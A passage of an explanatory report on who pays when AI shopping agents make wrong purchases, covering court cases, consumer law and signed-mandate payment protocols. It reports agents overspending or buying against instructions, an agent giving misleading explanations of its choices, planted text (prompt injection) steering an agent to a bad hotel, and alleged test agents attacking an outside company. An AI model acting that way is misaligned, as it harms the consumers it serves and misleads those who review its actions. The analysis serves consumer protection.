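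When a thief places the order in case 4, the guest hasn't approved any intent, so the ordinary rules on fraud apply. If the guest had asked for a room in Oregon and text planted by an attacker made the agent book one in Maine, the purchase would deviate from the guest's intent, and the outline doesn't exclude errors that an attacker caused. But if the text only steered the agent to a worse hotel that met every recorded limit, the guest couldn't show a deviation.

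### When a shop bars AI agents

Some shops don't want orders from agents, and others reject them by accident. OpenAI warns that some websites may block agents unintentionally and that fraud systems may decline or cancel legitimate purchases, according to Pogorelec. A consumer whose order fails this way should get any held money back, but may lose a low price or the last room. None of the services compared here appears to promise compensation for that loss.

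The main legal dispute over such a ban is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a temporary order in March 2026 barring the agent from its site. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, lifted the order on 4 August, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court found Amazon unlikely to win its claim that the agent had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws. In the court's view, it was the user who accessed the site, through the agent.

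Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. On 10 September the court left its August decision in place, the latest ruling in the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Judge Milan Smith had written that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) noted that the August decision concerned only the temporary order and that the lawsuit was still going on.

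Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. That goes further than the ruling, which considered whether Amazon was likely to win under particular hacking laws. A shop may still have claims based on its contract with the user, and it can try to block agents with software or decline to accept their orders.

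A shop's ban on AI agents doesn't automatically cancel the consumer's rights if an order goes through. A shop that takes the money and sends the wrong item still owes a remedy, and a European shopper can still return most goods within 14 days. But the shop might refuse a voluntary refund because the customer broke its terms by using an agent. It might also close the customer's account, which could make it harder to find the order, start a return or use refunded store credit.

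## Legal claims against the company that runs the agent

An agent's mistake can cost more than the price of the purchase. Suppose the guest in case 2 discovers on the day of travel that the $280 room is in Portland, Maine. They pay $420 for the last available room in Portland, Oregon, miss a concert for which they had bought a $90 ticket, and owe a $35 overdraft fee because both room charges came out of the same bank account. If the right room would have cost $300, the mistake has cost them $525 (280 + 420 − 300 + 90 + 35). A full refund from the hotel in Maine would still leave them $245 out of pocket.

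The hotel did nothing wrong and doesn't owe the $245, so the guest has to seek it from the agent provider. Goodwin calls disputes between users and providers "where the real risk lives", because no payment statute settles them. No court appears to have decided such a dispute over a shopping agent's purchase yet.

### Breach of contract

To win a contract claim, the guest must show that the provider promised something, broke the promise and caused the loss. Damages can include further losses that the provider could have foreseen when it made the contract. The cost of a second hotel room is an obvious result of booking the wrong city. The concert is harder to claim for, especially if the contract was made when the guest signed up, months before planning the trip. The guest also can't recover money that a prompt cancellation would have saved.

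The main obstacle to a legal claim is finding a promise that the company made about its service. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood in November 2025. None of the six companies clearly described its service's features or promised any level of quality.

A guest may find a better promise in the product itself. If the app has a box marked "maximum price" and the guest enters $300, the provider has arguably promised that the agent will not spend more than that. Goodwin expects purchases to match the preferences that users select from a menu, unless the system malfunctions, and expects most disputes to be about details that nobody mentioned. Case 1 is therefore a fairly strong contract claim. Case 2 is a weak one, because the guest would have to argue that the provider also implicitly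 promised to take reasonable care over unclear instructions.

UK and EU law sets standards for these services even if the company's terms don't promise them. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to perform services with reasonable care and skill. The EU's Digital Content Directive requires a digital service to match its contract and work as consumers can reasonably expect. The directive's remedies are a repair, a lower price or an end to the contract, and these may be worth only a month's subscription. National law determines whether the consumer can also claim the cost of a mistaken hotel booking.

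### Negligence and purely financial loss

In a negligence claim, the guest must prove that the provider owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a careful company and caused the loss. A provider whose agent never compares $360 with a $300 limit looks careless. It is less clear that a careful provider's agent would always ask which Portland the guest means. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz cautions that care considered reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards are settled, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). A court could also reduce the damages in case 2 because the guest carelessly left out the state.

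Under the economic loss rule, a provider may owe nothing even if it was careless. Courts in the US and the UK generally reject negligence claims for financial loss that doesn't result from an injury or damage to property. They expect people who have a contract to rely on it instead. In 2022 California's Supreme Court applied the rule to reject a homeowner's claim that Wells Fargo had carelessly handled requests to change a mortgage. The guest's entire $525 loss, including the missed concert, is purely financial, so the rule could bar a negligence claim for it.

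False information is a partial exception. Jake Moffatt won damages from Air Canada for negligent misrepresentation even though the loss was purely financial. If an agent tells a guest that a room is refundable when the hotel's page lists it as non-refundable, the guest could try the same claim against the provider. The guest would have to prove that they reasonably relied on the statement, and providers' warnings make that harder. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for example, US users agree not to rely on output "as a sole source of truth". If an agent buys a room without describing it first, the guest has no statement to rely on.

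### Duties of an agent in law

The guest may have another claim if the provider is legally their agent. A legal agent owes the principal obedience, loyalty, and the care and competence normal for that kind of work. These duties can support a claim for financial loss, so the economic loss rule is less of a problem. In case 2, a guest whose calendar showed a flight to Oregon could argue that a competent booking agent would have checked the calendar.

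The duty of loyalty matters most when a provider earns commission. Suppose an agent books a $290 room instead of an equally good one at $270, and the hotel secretly pays the provider $30. The guest could claim the $20 difference. Under general agency law, they could instead demand the $30, even if they couldn't prove the other room was as good. The provider can avoid this claim by disclosing the commission and getting the guest's informed consent.

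The guest first has to prove that the provider is legally their agent, which most providers would deny. One US court has been willing to consider a software company an agent. PYMNTS reports that it let discrimination claims against Workday, which sells hiring software, go ahead on the theory that its AI screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers using it. The case offers the guest limited help because the claims did not concern what a software company owes its own customer. A court would also have little engineering practice to judge loyalty by. Desai and Riedl find that current computer science lacks duties of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest.

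### Product liability

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to argue that an AI agent had a defective design or inadequate safeguards, or that its developer didn't warn users about its limits. Florida's attorney general has used this theory in a lawsuit against OpenAI. But the economic loss rule would usually apply again to a US claim over a wrong booking.

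The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, covers software and applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Its recitals include software used through the cloud and treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Claimants have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, unless the company disproves it. A company can't exclude this liability in its terms.

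These rules would suit claims about AI agents well, except that they cover only three kinds of damage: death or injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the person doesn't use professionally. The recitals state that "pure economic loss" should not by itself trigger liability, and they define a defect as a lack of safety, not unfitness for use. An agent that books a $360 room despite a $300 limit has done its job badly without endangering anyone.

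A purchase could fall under the directive if it caused physical harm. Suppose a user tells an agent about a nut allergy, the agent orders food containing nuts, and the user becomes ill. If a court found the agent unsafe, the user could claim medical costs and lost earnings, though the provider would argue that the user should have read the label. The UK's and India's own product liability laws also exclude purely financial loss. However, Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, suggest that in India a chatbot's false information about refunds may count as a "deficiency in services".

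### Deceptive and unfair practices

A provider that exaggerates what its agent can do may break consumer protection law. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business conduct. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) describes deception as a material statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. An advertisement promising that an agent "never goes over your budget" would be deceptive if the agent regularly overspent.

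The FTC has brought several cases about exaggerated claims for AI, including those against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado (Sayyed, 2026). The DoNotPay case concerned claims about an AI "robot lawyer" (Covington, *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy*, 2026).

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on companies that secretly distort their AI systems' output for ideological reasons. Under the draft, technical errors and hallucinations (false statements that an AI model makes up) wouldn't automatically break the law, according to Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026). An honest mistake in a booking probably wouldn't either. It would be easier to accuse a provider of deception if it promised impartial advice and hid its commissions.

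The FTC is also unlikely to extend the law to ordinary errors. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* describes a federal initiative to avoid legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation" and to reconsider existing orders on the same ground. The agency can still act against misleading claims about what AI products can do (Holland & Knight, 2026).

Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, but they can use similar state laws. California's Unfair Competition Law lets people who lost money through an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice seek restitution. Restitution generally means recovering money in which they had an ownership interest, so the law suits a claim for the agent's subscription fee better than a claim for a missed concert. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act does allow damages for some kinds of deception, and companies can't make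 consumers waive its protections.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law on 16 November 2026. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges unsafe tests let AI agents reach outside systems. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 700 test agents allegedly attacked the AI company Hugging Face over two and a half days in July. Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation and court orders on how OpenAI tests its models. The case could influence how courts judge a company's control over its agents, but it isn't about purchases, and civil penalties don't compensate shoppers.

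### California's AB 316 and the federal draft

Under California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. For example, if an agent books a $360 room despite a $300 limit, the provider can't defend itself by arguing that the agent made its own decision.

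Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote AB 316, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Its effect on a consumer's claim may be small. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant winning with this argument, and Air Canada was its only example of a company trying it. It also noted that claimants must still prove every part of their case. The law therefore leaves the economic loss rule and the provider's contract terms in place.

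Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final law lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A provider could still argue in case 2 that the guest caused the problem by writing only "Portland", and in case 4 it could blame the attacker who planted the text.

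The word "used" could also affect consumers. If a hotel sued a guest over an agent's booking, the hotel might argue that the guest used the AI and so can't blame the AI either. The guest could reply that an unpaid hotel bill isn't a harm caused by AI.

Congress has not passed a comparable law for shopping agents. According to Forkast, a June 2026 discussion draft called the AI AGENT Act would set up a registration system and make the FTC the main authority for consumer agents. In July, the Congressional Research Service found no federal guidance specifically on AI agents.

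### Disclaimers, caps and arbitration clauses

Even a good claim may be worth little under the provider's terms. OpenAI provides its US service "as is" and disclaims responsibility for indirect and consequential losses, which probably include the concert and the overdraft fee. It limits its total liability to what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, or $100 if that is more. On a $360 loss, a user paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, and a free user at most $100. For a user paying $200 a month, the cap would be $2,400, so the exclusion of consequential losses would matter more.

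OpenAI's separate terms for agents add to the problem. Under them, users are responsible for transactions and must also give the agent clear instructions and supervise it in a way that suits the task. The company could argue that the guest in case 2 neither gave clear instructions nor supervised the agent properly.

These clauses apply only as far as the law allows. California law, which governs OpenAI's US terms, doesn't let a company exclude responsibility for its own fraud or deliberate harm. Courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, which in California means one that is unfair both in how the consumer came to accept it and in its effect. A take-it-or-leave-it contract helps show the first kind of unfairness, but courts often accept liability caps, so a consumer can't count on defeating one. Frankfurt Kurnit adds that courts may look critically at disclaimers from a company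 that designed or controlled the agent. A contract between the provider and a merchant about who pays for mistakes doesn't bind the consumer.

OpenAI gives European consumers much better terms. Its *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover the UK, promise "reasonable skill and care" and let consumers sue in their local courts. OpenAI accepts liability for losses that it causes by breaking these terms or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user accepted the terms. The $100 cap applies only to business users. OpenAI's terms for agents also apply in Europe, including the clause that makes users responsible for purchases, so a European consumer might have to challenge that clause.

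Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides. The UK has a similar test. Pandit and colleagues argue that AI companies' terms may fail the EU test because they make users solely liable for output while giving them no real control over the model. They also found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, applied only Chinese law to its users, but a European consumer could normally still rely on the mandatory protections of their home country if the company directed its service there.

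In the US, OpenAI's terms require users to settle most disputes through arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court. Users can opt out within 30 days of creating an account, before most of them have a complaint. They can still bring individual claims in small claims court, but the terms ban class actions. US courts usually enforce such bans. In *AT&T Mobility v Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld an arbitration clause with a class-action ban in a dispute over about $30 in sales tax.

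### The cost of pursuing $360

The table compares the routes for a guest who has lost $360 in case 1 and hasn't got it back from the hotel or card issuer.

| Route | Cost to the guest | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Small claims court | A small fee and several hours | Proving a breach and getting past the liability cap |
| Arbitration | Usually a limited fee and several months | The same, with very limited rights of appeal |
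| Class action | Usually nothing up front | Bans in US terms, and mistakes that differ between users |
| UK Financial Ombudsman Service | Nothing | Covers financial firms, not most agent providers |
| Regulator | Nothing | The regulator chooses its cases and may not seek compensation |

Small claims court is the most practical route for an individual US consumer. In California, filing a claim of this size costs $30, and neither side normally has a lawyer. If the guest has a 50% chance of recovering the full $360 plus the filing fee, and values their time at $150, they would gain $15 on average (0.5 × $390 − $30 − $150). If they had used the room and were claiming only the $60 over the limit, they would lose $135 on average. With a $240 cap, even the $360 claim would not be worth pursuing.

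Guests who live outside California may also have trouble bringing a small claim. OpenAI's terms allow small claims but send most court cases to San Francisco, and they don't make clear whether a small claim can go ahead elsewhere. A guest in Chicago who had to travel for the hearing would spend more than the claim is worth. European guests can use their local courts, but British guests have their contract with OpenAI's US company, so they might have trouble enforcing a judgment if it refused to pay.

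Before arbitration, a user must give OpenAI notice and allow 60 days to settle. The hearing takes place by video where possible, and OpenAI won't claim its legal costs unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous. In US consumer cases the company usually pays most of the arbitrator's fees, which can easily exceed $360, so it has a reason to settle early. Lawyers sometimes file many similar claims at once to increase this pressure, but OpenAI's terms limit the fees by grouping such claims in batches of up to 50, with one set of fees for each batch.

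Class actions work best when the same fault affects many people. If an agent ignored hotel taxes whenever it applied a spending limit and 50,000 users each lost $25, the total would be $1.25 million, but hardly any would sue alone. In the EU, approved consumer organisations can seek compensation for a group under the Representative Actions Directive. A group claim is less suitable for case 2, because a court would have to look at what each user wrote and what information the agent had.

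Regulators also need a pattern before they act. In the UK, the CMA can order compensation for every affected consumer. The FTC has narrower powers to recover money because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that it could not use its main route to federal court for that purpose. A complaint to either agency is free and may help the agency find a pattern, but it seldom resolves one person's wrong booking.

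For an ordinary mistake, the guest can start by asking the provider for compensation, attaching a copy of the instruction and a list of the losses. The provider may pay $360 or offer a free month of service rather than answer a small claim. If it refuses, a formal claim makes most sense when the loss is several hundred dollars, the agent broke a clear limit and the terms don't cap the provider's liability below the loss.

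## Logs and signed instructions as evidence

A guest who complains about a wrong hotel booking may have to prove what they asked for, how the AI agent interpreted it, what the agent saw on the hotel's page, what it bought, and who approved the purchase. Different companies hold this information today, and some may not keep a record of it.

| Fact | Who usually holds it | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
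| What the consumer asked for | Consumer, agent provider | The consumer may have deleted the conversation |
| What the agent understood | Agent provider | The provider may not store the agent's interpretation |
| What the agent saw | Agent provider, merchant | The provider may not save pages, and the merchant may have changed them |
| What the agent bought | Merchant, agent provider | The issuer sees only the merchant, amount and date |
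| Who approved it | Agent provider, wallet or issuer | A login identifies an account, not a person |

Even complete records may not link to one another. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The retailer may recognise the provider without knowing which agent placed the order, and the payment service may use a different label for the same customer. Luitel found a similar problem in doctoral research on data breaches, where mismatched identifiers across records fragmented an organisation's history.

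### How signed mandates work

A digital signature lets anyone check who approved a document and whether it has changed since. The signer's device creates the signature with a long secret number called the private key, and others check it with a linked number called the public key. These systems also use hashes, short codes calculated from a text. Changing $300 to $360 in the text gives a completely different hash, so if one document contains the hash of another, nobody can replace the second document unnoticed.

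Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses both techniques to record what a consumer allowed an agent to buy. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what method. It goes to the company that supplies the payment token, such as a digital wallet provider, and to the merchant's payment processor.

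If the consumer is present, they approve the finished order. If the agent will buy alone, the consumer first approves "open" mandates, which contain limits, and the agent later completes them with "closed" mandates for a particular order. A hotel booking would work like this:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates, and a screen shows them to the consumer. Ordinary software must run this screen, not an AI model.
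2. The consumer approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs them. They include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The agent chooses a room, and the hotel signs the order.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates. Each contains a hash of the hotel's order and a hash of the matching open mandate.
5. The wallet checks the payment against the consumer's limits and releases a token.
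6. The hotel checks that the order is the one it signed and that it meets the limits in the checkout mandate. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order.
7. The hotel and the processor return signed receipts, each containing a hash of the mandate it accepted.

An investigator can repeat these checks months later, but only if every company calculates the hash from exactly the same text. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of the documentation for Google's shopping protocol, therefore requires companies to put the data into a standard format before signing it.

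Google's documentation expects consumers to delegate purchases in this way "in the near future". For now, its sample agents pay imitation payment companies.

### A mandate for the Portland booking

Suppose the consumer asks for a refundable room in Portland on 14 August for at most $300, and lets the agent book alone. The open mandates might contain these entries:

| Mandate | Entry | Built into AP2? |
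|---|---|---|
| Payment | Amount: US dollars, maximum 30000 cents | Yes |
| Payment | Link: hash of the open checkout mandate | Yes |
| Checkout | City: Portland | No |
| Checkout | Stay: 14 to 15 August | No |
| Checkout | Cancellation: free until 13 August | No |
| Both | The agent's public key | Yes |
| Both | Expiry: midnight today | Yes |

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines limits on details such as the price, the merchant, the exact items and the payment date, but not on a hotel's location, the dates of a stay or the cancellation terms. Developers can add limits if they specify how software should check them. If a hotel's software doesn't recognise an added limit, it must treat that limit as not met. The agent then can't book alone, but it can ask the consumer to approve the finished order. Alternatively, the agent could search first and list the exact room rates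 the consumer would accept, though those rooms might sell out.

Companies also have to read the entries the same way. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but its own example gives 100.50.

In case 1, the wallet checks the $360 room against the $300 limit and refuses to release a token. If it skips the check, the guest can use the signed limit and the signed order to prove that the agent overspent. The limit applies to the amount charged, so a $285 room that costs $325 after tax also fails the check if the hotel charges the tax with the booking. A non-refundable room at $290 fails only if the hotel's software can check the cancellation entry.

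The hotel may not see the $300 limit, because it is in the payment mandate. This weakens the guest's argument that the hotel knew the agent had no authority to book the room. The guest could reply that the hotel's payment processor saw the limit and that the hotel should be treated as knowing what its processor knew.

In case 2, the booking in Maine passes every check because the mandate gives the city only as "Portland". The signature proves that the consumer approved that word. It doesn't prove what the consumer first typed or whether the agent had seen a flight to Oregon in the consumer's calendar, because AP2 lets developers decide how an agent turns a request into a mandate. If the mandate had to name the state, the agent would have to choose between Maine and Oregon, and the consumer would have a chance to notice a wrong choice. But if the consumer approved "Portland, Maine" without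 noticing the mistake, the mandate would help the hotel and the provider in a dispute.

AP2 can help with the false listing in case 3 if the hotel includes its cancellation terms in the order it signs. AP2's sample order contains the line "30-day returns", and a hotel could similarly state "free cancellation until 13 August". The guest would then have better evidence than a screenshot. But AP2 doesn't prescribe what an order contains, and the hotel may have made the false promise only on its unsigned listing page.

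In case 4, a thief who has only the guest's password can't approve a new mandate if approval requires a fingerprint, but might still be able to direct the agent under one the guest approved earlier. AP2 relies on the consumer's limits to contain the damage from planted text, on the assumption that nobody can prevent prompt injection. An attacker can't make the agent pay $900, but can steer it to a bad hotel at $290. Every signature will be valid, so the booking will look normal unless the provider kept a copy of the page containing the hidden text.

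### Visa, Mastercard and EMVCo

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol with the internet company Cloudflare in October 2025, mainly to help merchants tell approved shopping agents from malicious bots. The agent sends the merchant a signed message saying that it wants to view or buy a particular product and whether the consumer is already a customer. The message can also include payment details, but it doesn't include the consumer's limits. In a Visa dispute, the instruction that the agent provider sends to Visa before receiving a payment credential would be better evidence.

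Mastercard's Agent Pay identifies the agent through registration and a token. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, adds a single record linking the cardholder's identity, the consumer's instruction and the agent's dealings with the merchant, according to PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys*. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that Mastercard intends to integrate Verifiable Intent with Verifiable Credentials, a standard format for signed digital proofs, which would make a consumer's authorisation easier to carry from one service to another.

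Mastercard promotes this record as a way to resolve disputes quickly, but the draft specification, *Verifiable Intent*, excludes dispute resolution. It lets software enforce limits on the amount, payee and merchant, but treats a product's name, brand, colour and size only as background information. The record could therefore prove that a $360 booking exceeded the limit, but it might not stop an agent from buying the wrong product if the price is within the limit.

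EMVCo, which the six largest card networks own, is working on instructions that cover more than one purchase. Its draft framework of 1 September 2026 proposes "Intent Services", through which companies could register a consumer's instruction and look it up before, during and after a payment (EMVCo (2026)). PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. Purchases of $70, $90 and $80 are within the limit, but a fourth of $75 brings the total to $315. AP2 also allows a monthly budget, but someone has to keep the running total. If the agent pays through two wallets, neither may have a record of the other's spending, whereas a shared service could track both.

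Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* (2026) points out that if a customer revises or cancels a standing instruction, the parties to a dispute must be able to establish what it allowed at the time of the purchase. A register that kept only the latest version would be of little use for this.

| System | What it records | What it provides for disputes |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Limits, order, payment and receipts | Steps for checking the records, but no rules on retention, retrieval or how to decide |
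| Trusted Agent Protocol | Agent's identity and interest in a product, whether the consumer is known | Nothing specific in Visa's launch announcement |
| Agent Pay | Registered agent and its token | Mastercard's ordinary rules |
| Verifiable Intent | Cardholder, instruction and purchase | Evidence, but no procedure |
| EMVCo's draft | Instruction and its current status | Later retrieval by authorised companies, but no rule on who wins |

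EMVCo took comments on the draft until 30 September, and nobody has to adopt it. A month after the draft's release, merchants, issuers and networks still didn't routinely exchange information about what consumers had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). In Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026), the payments consultant Eric Grover said reaching agreement between competing networks is "notoriously slow and highly political".

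### Approval without understanding

A mandate with a valid signature is evidence that someone approved a purchase, but it can't show whether they understood what they were approving. Rolfe reports in *When AI shops on your behalf, who owns the transaction?* that Monica Eaton, who runs the dispute company Chargebacks911, expects a new type of chargeback. In these cases, the payment is authenticated, the merchant made no error and nobody broke into the account, but the customer didn't want the purchase.

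*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) also argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not whether anyone validly gave it legal authority. For example, a child who knows the code to a parent's phone could approve a mandate that passes every technical check. The paper proposes registering AI agents and linking each one to a legally responsible person or company. This would tell the consumer whom to sue, but it would not resolve a dispute over an ambiguous instruction, such as which Portland the consumer meant.

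Signatures on paper have the same weakness, and courts use them anyway. Digital records can improve on paper by preserving what the consumer saw. In one of AP2's arrangements, the data the consumer signs includes the text of the approval screen. The documentation's example is a screen for a $150 pet rabbit, with the seller's name, quantity and total. A hotel screen could show "Portland, Maine" and "non-refundable" as clearly. If those words were hidden below a button, the record would help the guest argue that the screen was misleading.

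### Why the agent chose the room

A provider could ask the agent to explain each purchase and log the answer, but a language model's explanation may not describe what influenced its choice. An agent that picked a room because it was listed on a familiar website might say it chose the room for its good reviews. Such an explanation could mislead a court, especially if it sounds careful and reasonable.

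Records of the agent's searches, the pages it received, the rooms it compared and the model version are more useful than the agent's own account of its choice. An expert could use them to rerun the choice with one detail changed. Song and colleagues did something similar when they put a favoured site's name on an otherwise identical listing. If the agent chooses differently when the commission-paying site's name is removed, that is stronger evidence of bias than anything the agent wrote about itself.

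An AI agent can give different answers to the same request, so the expert has to repeat the test many times. The test may not be possible if the provider has withdrawn the model. Even without a test, saved pages can prove that a listing was false or reveal planted text.

### Logs that the provider can't rewrite

The provider that a consumer may want to sue often keeps the most important evidence, and it may also sign on the consumer's behalf. Under AP2, either the consumer approves the mandate with a credential from another company, such as a bank, or the provider obtains the consumer's approval on its own screen and signs with its own key. AP2's sample mandates use the provider's key. A signature made with that key shows that the provider vouched for the consumer's approval, which is weaker evidence when the provider is the defendant.

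A tamper-evident log makes it hard for the provider to alter records later without being detected. Each new entry includes the hash of the previous one. If the first entry records a request for a room in "Portland, Oregon" and the provider later changes it to "Portland, Maine", the hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash after it. If an independent company holds a copy of the last hash, anyone can detect the change. Without an outside copy, the provider could recalculate the whole chain and hide the change.

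This doesn't help if the provider records something false in the first place or leaves out an entry that would embarrass it. The simplest protection is to send the consumer a signed copy of the instruction before the agent starts. The hotel's and payment processor's receipts are a further check, because any purchase in their records should also appear in the provider's log.

Developers have published more ambitious designs as Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and which have no official standing. One draft proposes delegation receipts to address trust between a user and the company operating the agent. Another separates an agent's identity, its authority and the evidence of its actions. This separation is useful in a dispute because proving which agent booked a room doesn't prove that the agent had permission.

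### Private purchases

An agent's complete log can reveal more than a card statement. It might include the hotels a guest considered, the reason for the trip and the calendar entry the agent checked. If the agent can access a bank account, the log may also include account details. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a shopping task could give software access to more of an account than it needs.

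AP2 and Verifiable Intent use selective disclosure to limit what each company sees. The signed mandate contains hashes in place of sensitive details, and the agent reveals to each company only the details that company needs to check. If a guest approved five hotels, the one that gets the booking sees its own name and four hashes it can't read. The approval software can add dummy hashes to hide how many hotels the guest approved. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes using the same approach in disputes, so that the parties can check a payment's details without exposing other sensitive information.

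Selective disclosure doesn't protect the provider's own log, which has to contain the whole conversation to help interpret a vague instruction. The provider could encrypt that log and release only the part about the disputed booking. EMVCo's shared service could hold instructions for things people haven't bought yet, such as a medicine to order when the price falls. Advertisers would value that information, so the companies running such a service would need strict limits on how they use it.

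### How long to keep records and who can see them

A mandate's expiry date limits only how long the agent can buy. AP2's sample mandates expire after an hour, and AP2 sets no period for keeping the evidence. Visa requires providers to keep order confirmations for 120 days, but that period can end before a guest travels. A contract claim can come years later, because the usual time limit is four years for a written contract in California and six years in England.

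Keeping every page for six years would be costly and intrusive. A provider could keep the full log until the dispute period ends, then delete the conversation and pages unless the consumer has complained. It could keep the mandate, order and receipts longer. If the consumer saved their own copy of the conversation, a stored hash of the original would still show whether that copy was genuine.

Consumers also need a practical way to get the records. AP2's list of parties that may be able to supply mandates in a dispute includes the agent, merchant, wallet, card network and payment processor, but not the consumer. AP2 has no automated way to retrieve a mandate, although its documentation says one would be useful. In the EU and UK, people can request their personal data from a company, which normally has a month to respond. That may be too slow for a guest whose dispute deadline is next week.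 A button to download the instruction, the approval screen and the receipt would work better.

In the US, the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's authority and keeping auditable records. But Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require records that connect the different companies involved. An agent's provider could keep a thorough log that a hotel and card issuer can't match to a charge.

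### Who has to prove what

Good records matter more in some disputes than in others. When a US debit cardholder denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that they did. But a guest who sues the agent provider for ignoring a $300 limit has to prove that the limit existed, often from the provider's own log, and may lose a valid claim if the log is gone. American Express's planned guarantee creates a similar risk because it requires a record of the purchase intent from the agent.

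Courts can sometimes assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. US federal courts can generally make this assumption about lost electronic records only if the party intended to deprive the other side of them. A provider that routinely deletes logs after 30 days, before anyone complains, could usually avoid the assumption.

A fairer rule would require providers to keep a basic record. If a provider couldn't produce it, the consumer's account of the instruction would be presumed true as long as it was plausible. The EU already has a similar rule for defective products. If a manufacturer doesn't disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. That rule doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of a wrong booking, but lawmakers could adapt it.

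If a customer dislikes the room and falsely claims to have set a limit, a provider that keeps the record can easily disprove the claim. The presumption would therefore mainly affect providers that don't keep one. It would need an exception for logs deleted at the consumer's request, or people could erase the evidence and then benefit from the presumption.

A mandate also shouldn't decide the case automatically when it favours the company. Under EU payment law, a record of a card's use already isn't necessarily enough to prove the cardholder's consent. The same approach would suit mandates. A valid signature would count as evidence of approval, but the consumer could still show that a thief gave the approval, that the screen was misleading, or that the agent had left "Oregon" out of the request.

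## Making agent purchases reversible

A consumer can undo a reversible purchase at little cost within a known time, without proving that anyone was at fault. If the purchase isn't reversible, even a consumer with a perfect record of the agent's mistake still has to persuade a hotel, a bank or the agent provider to return the money.

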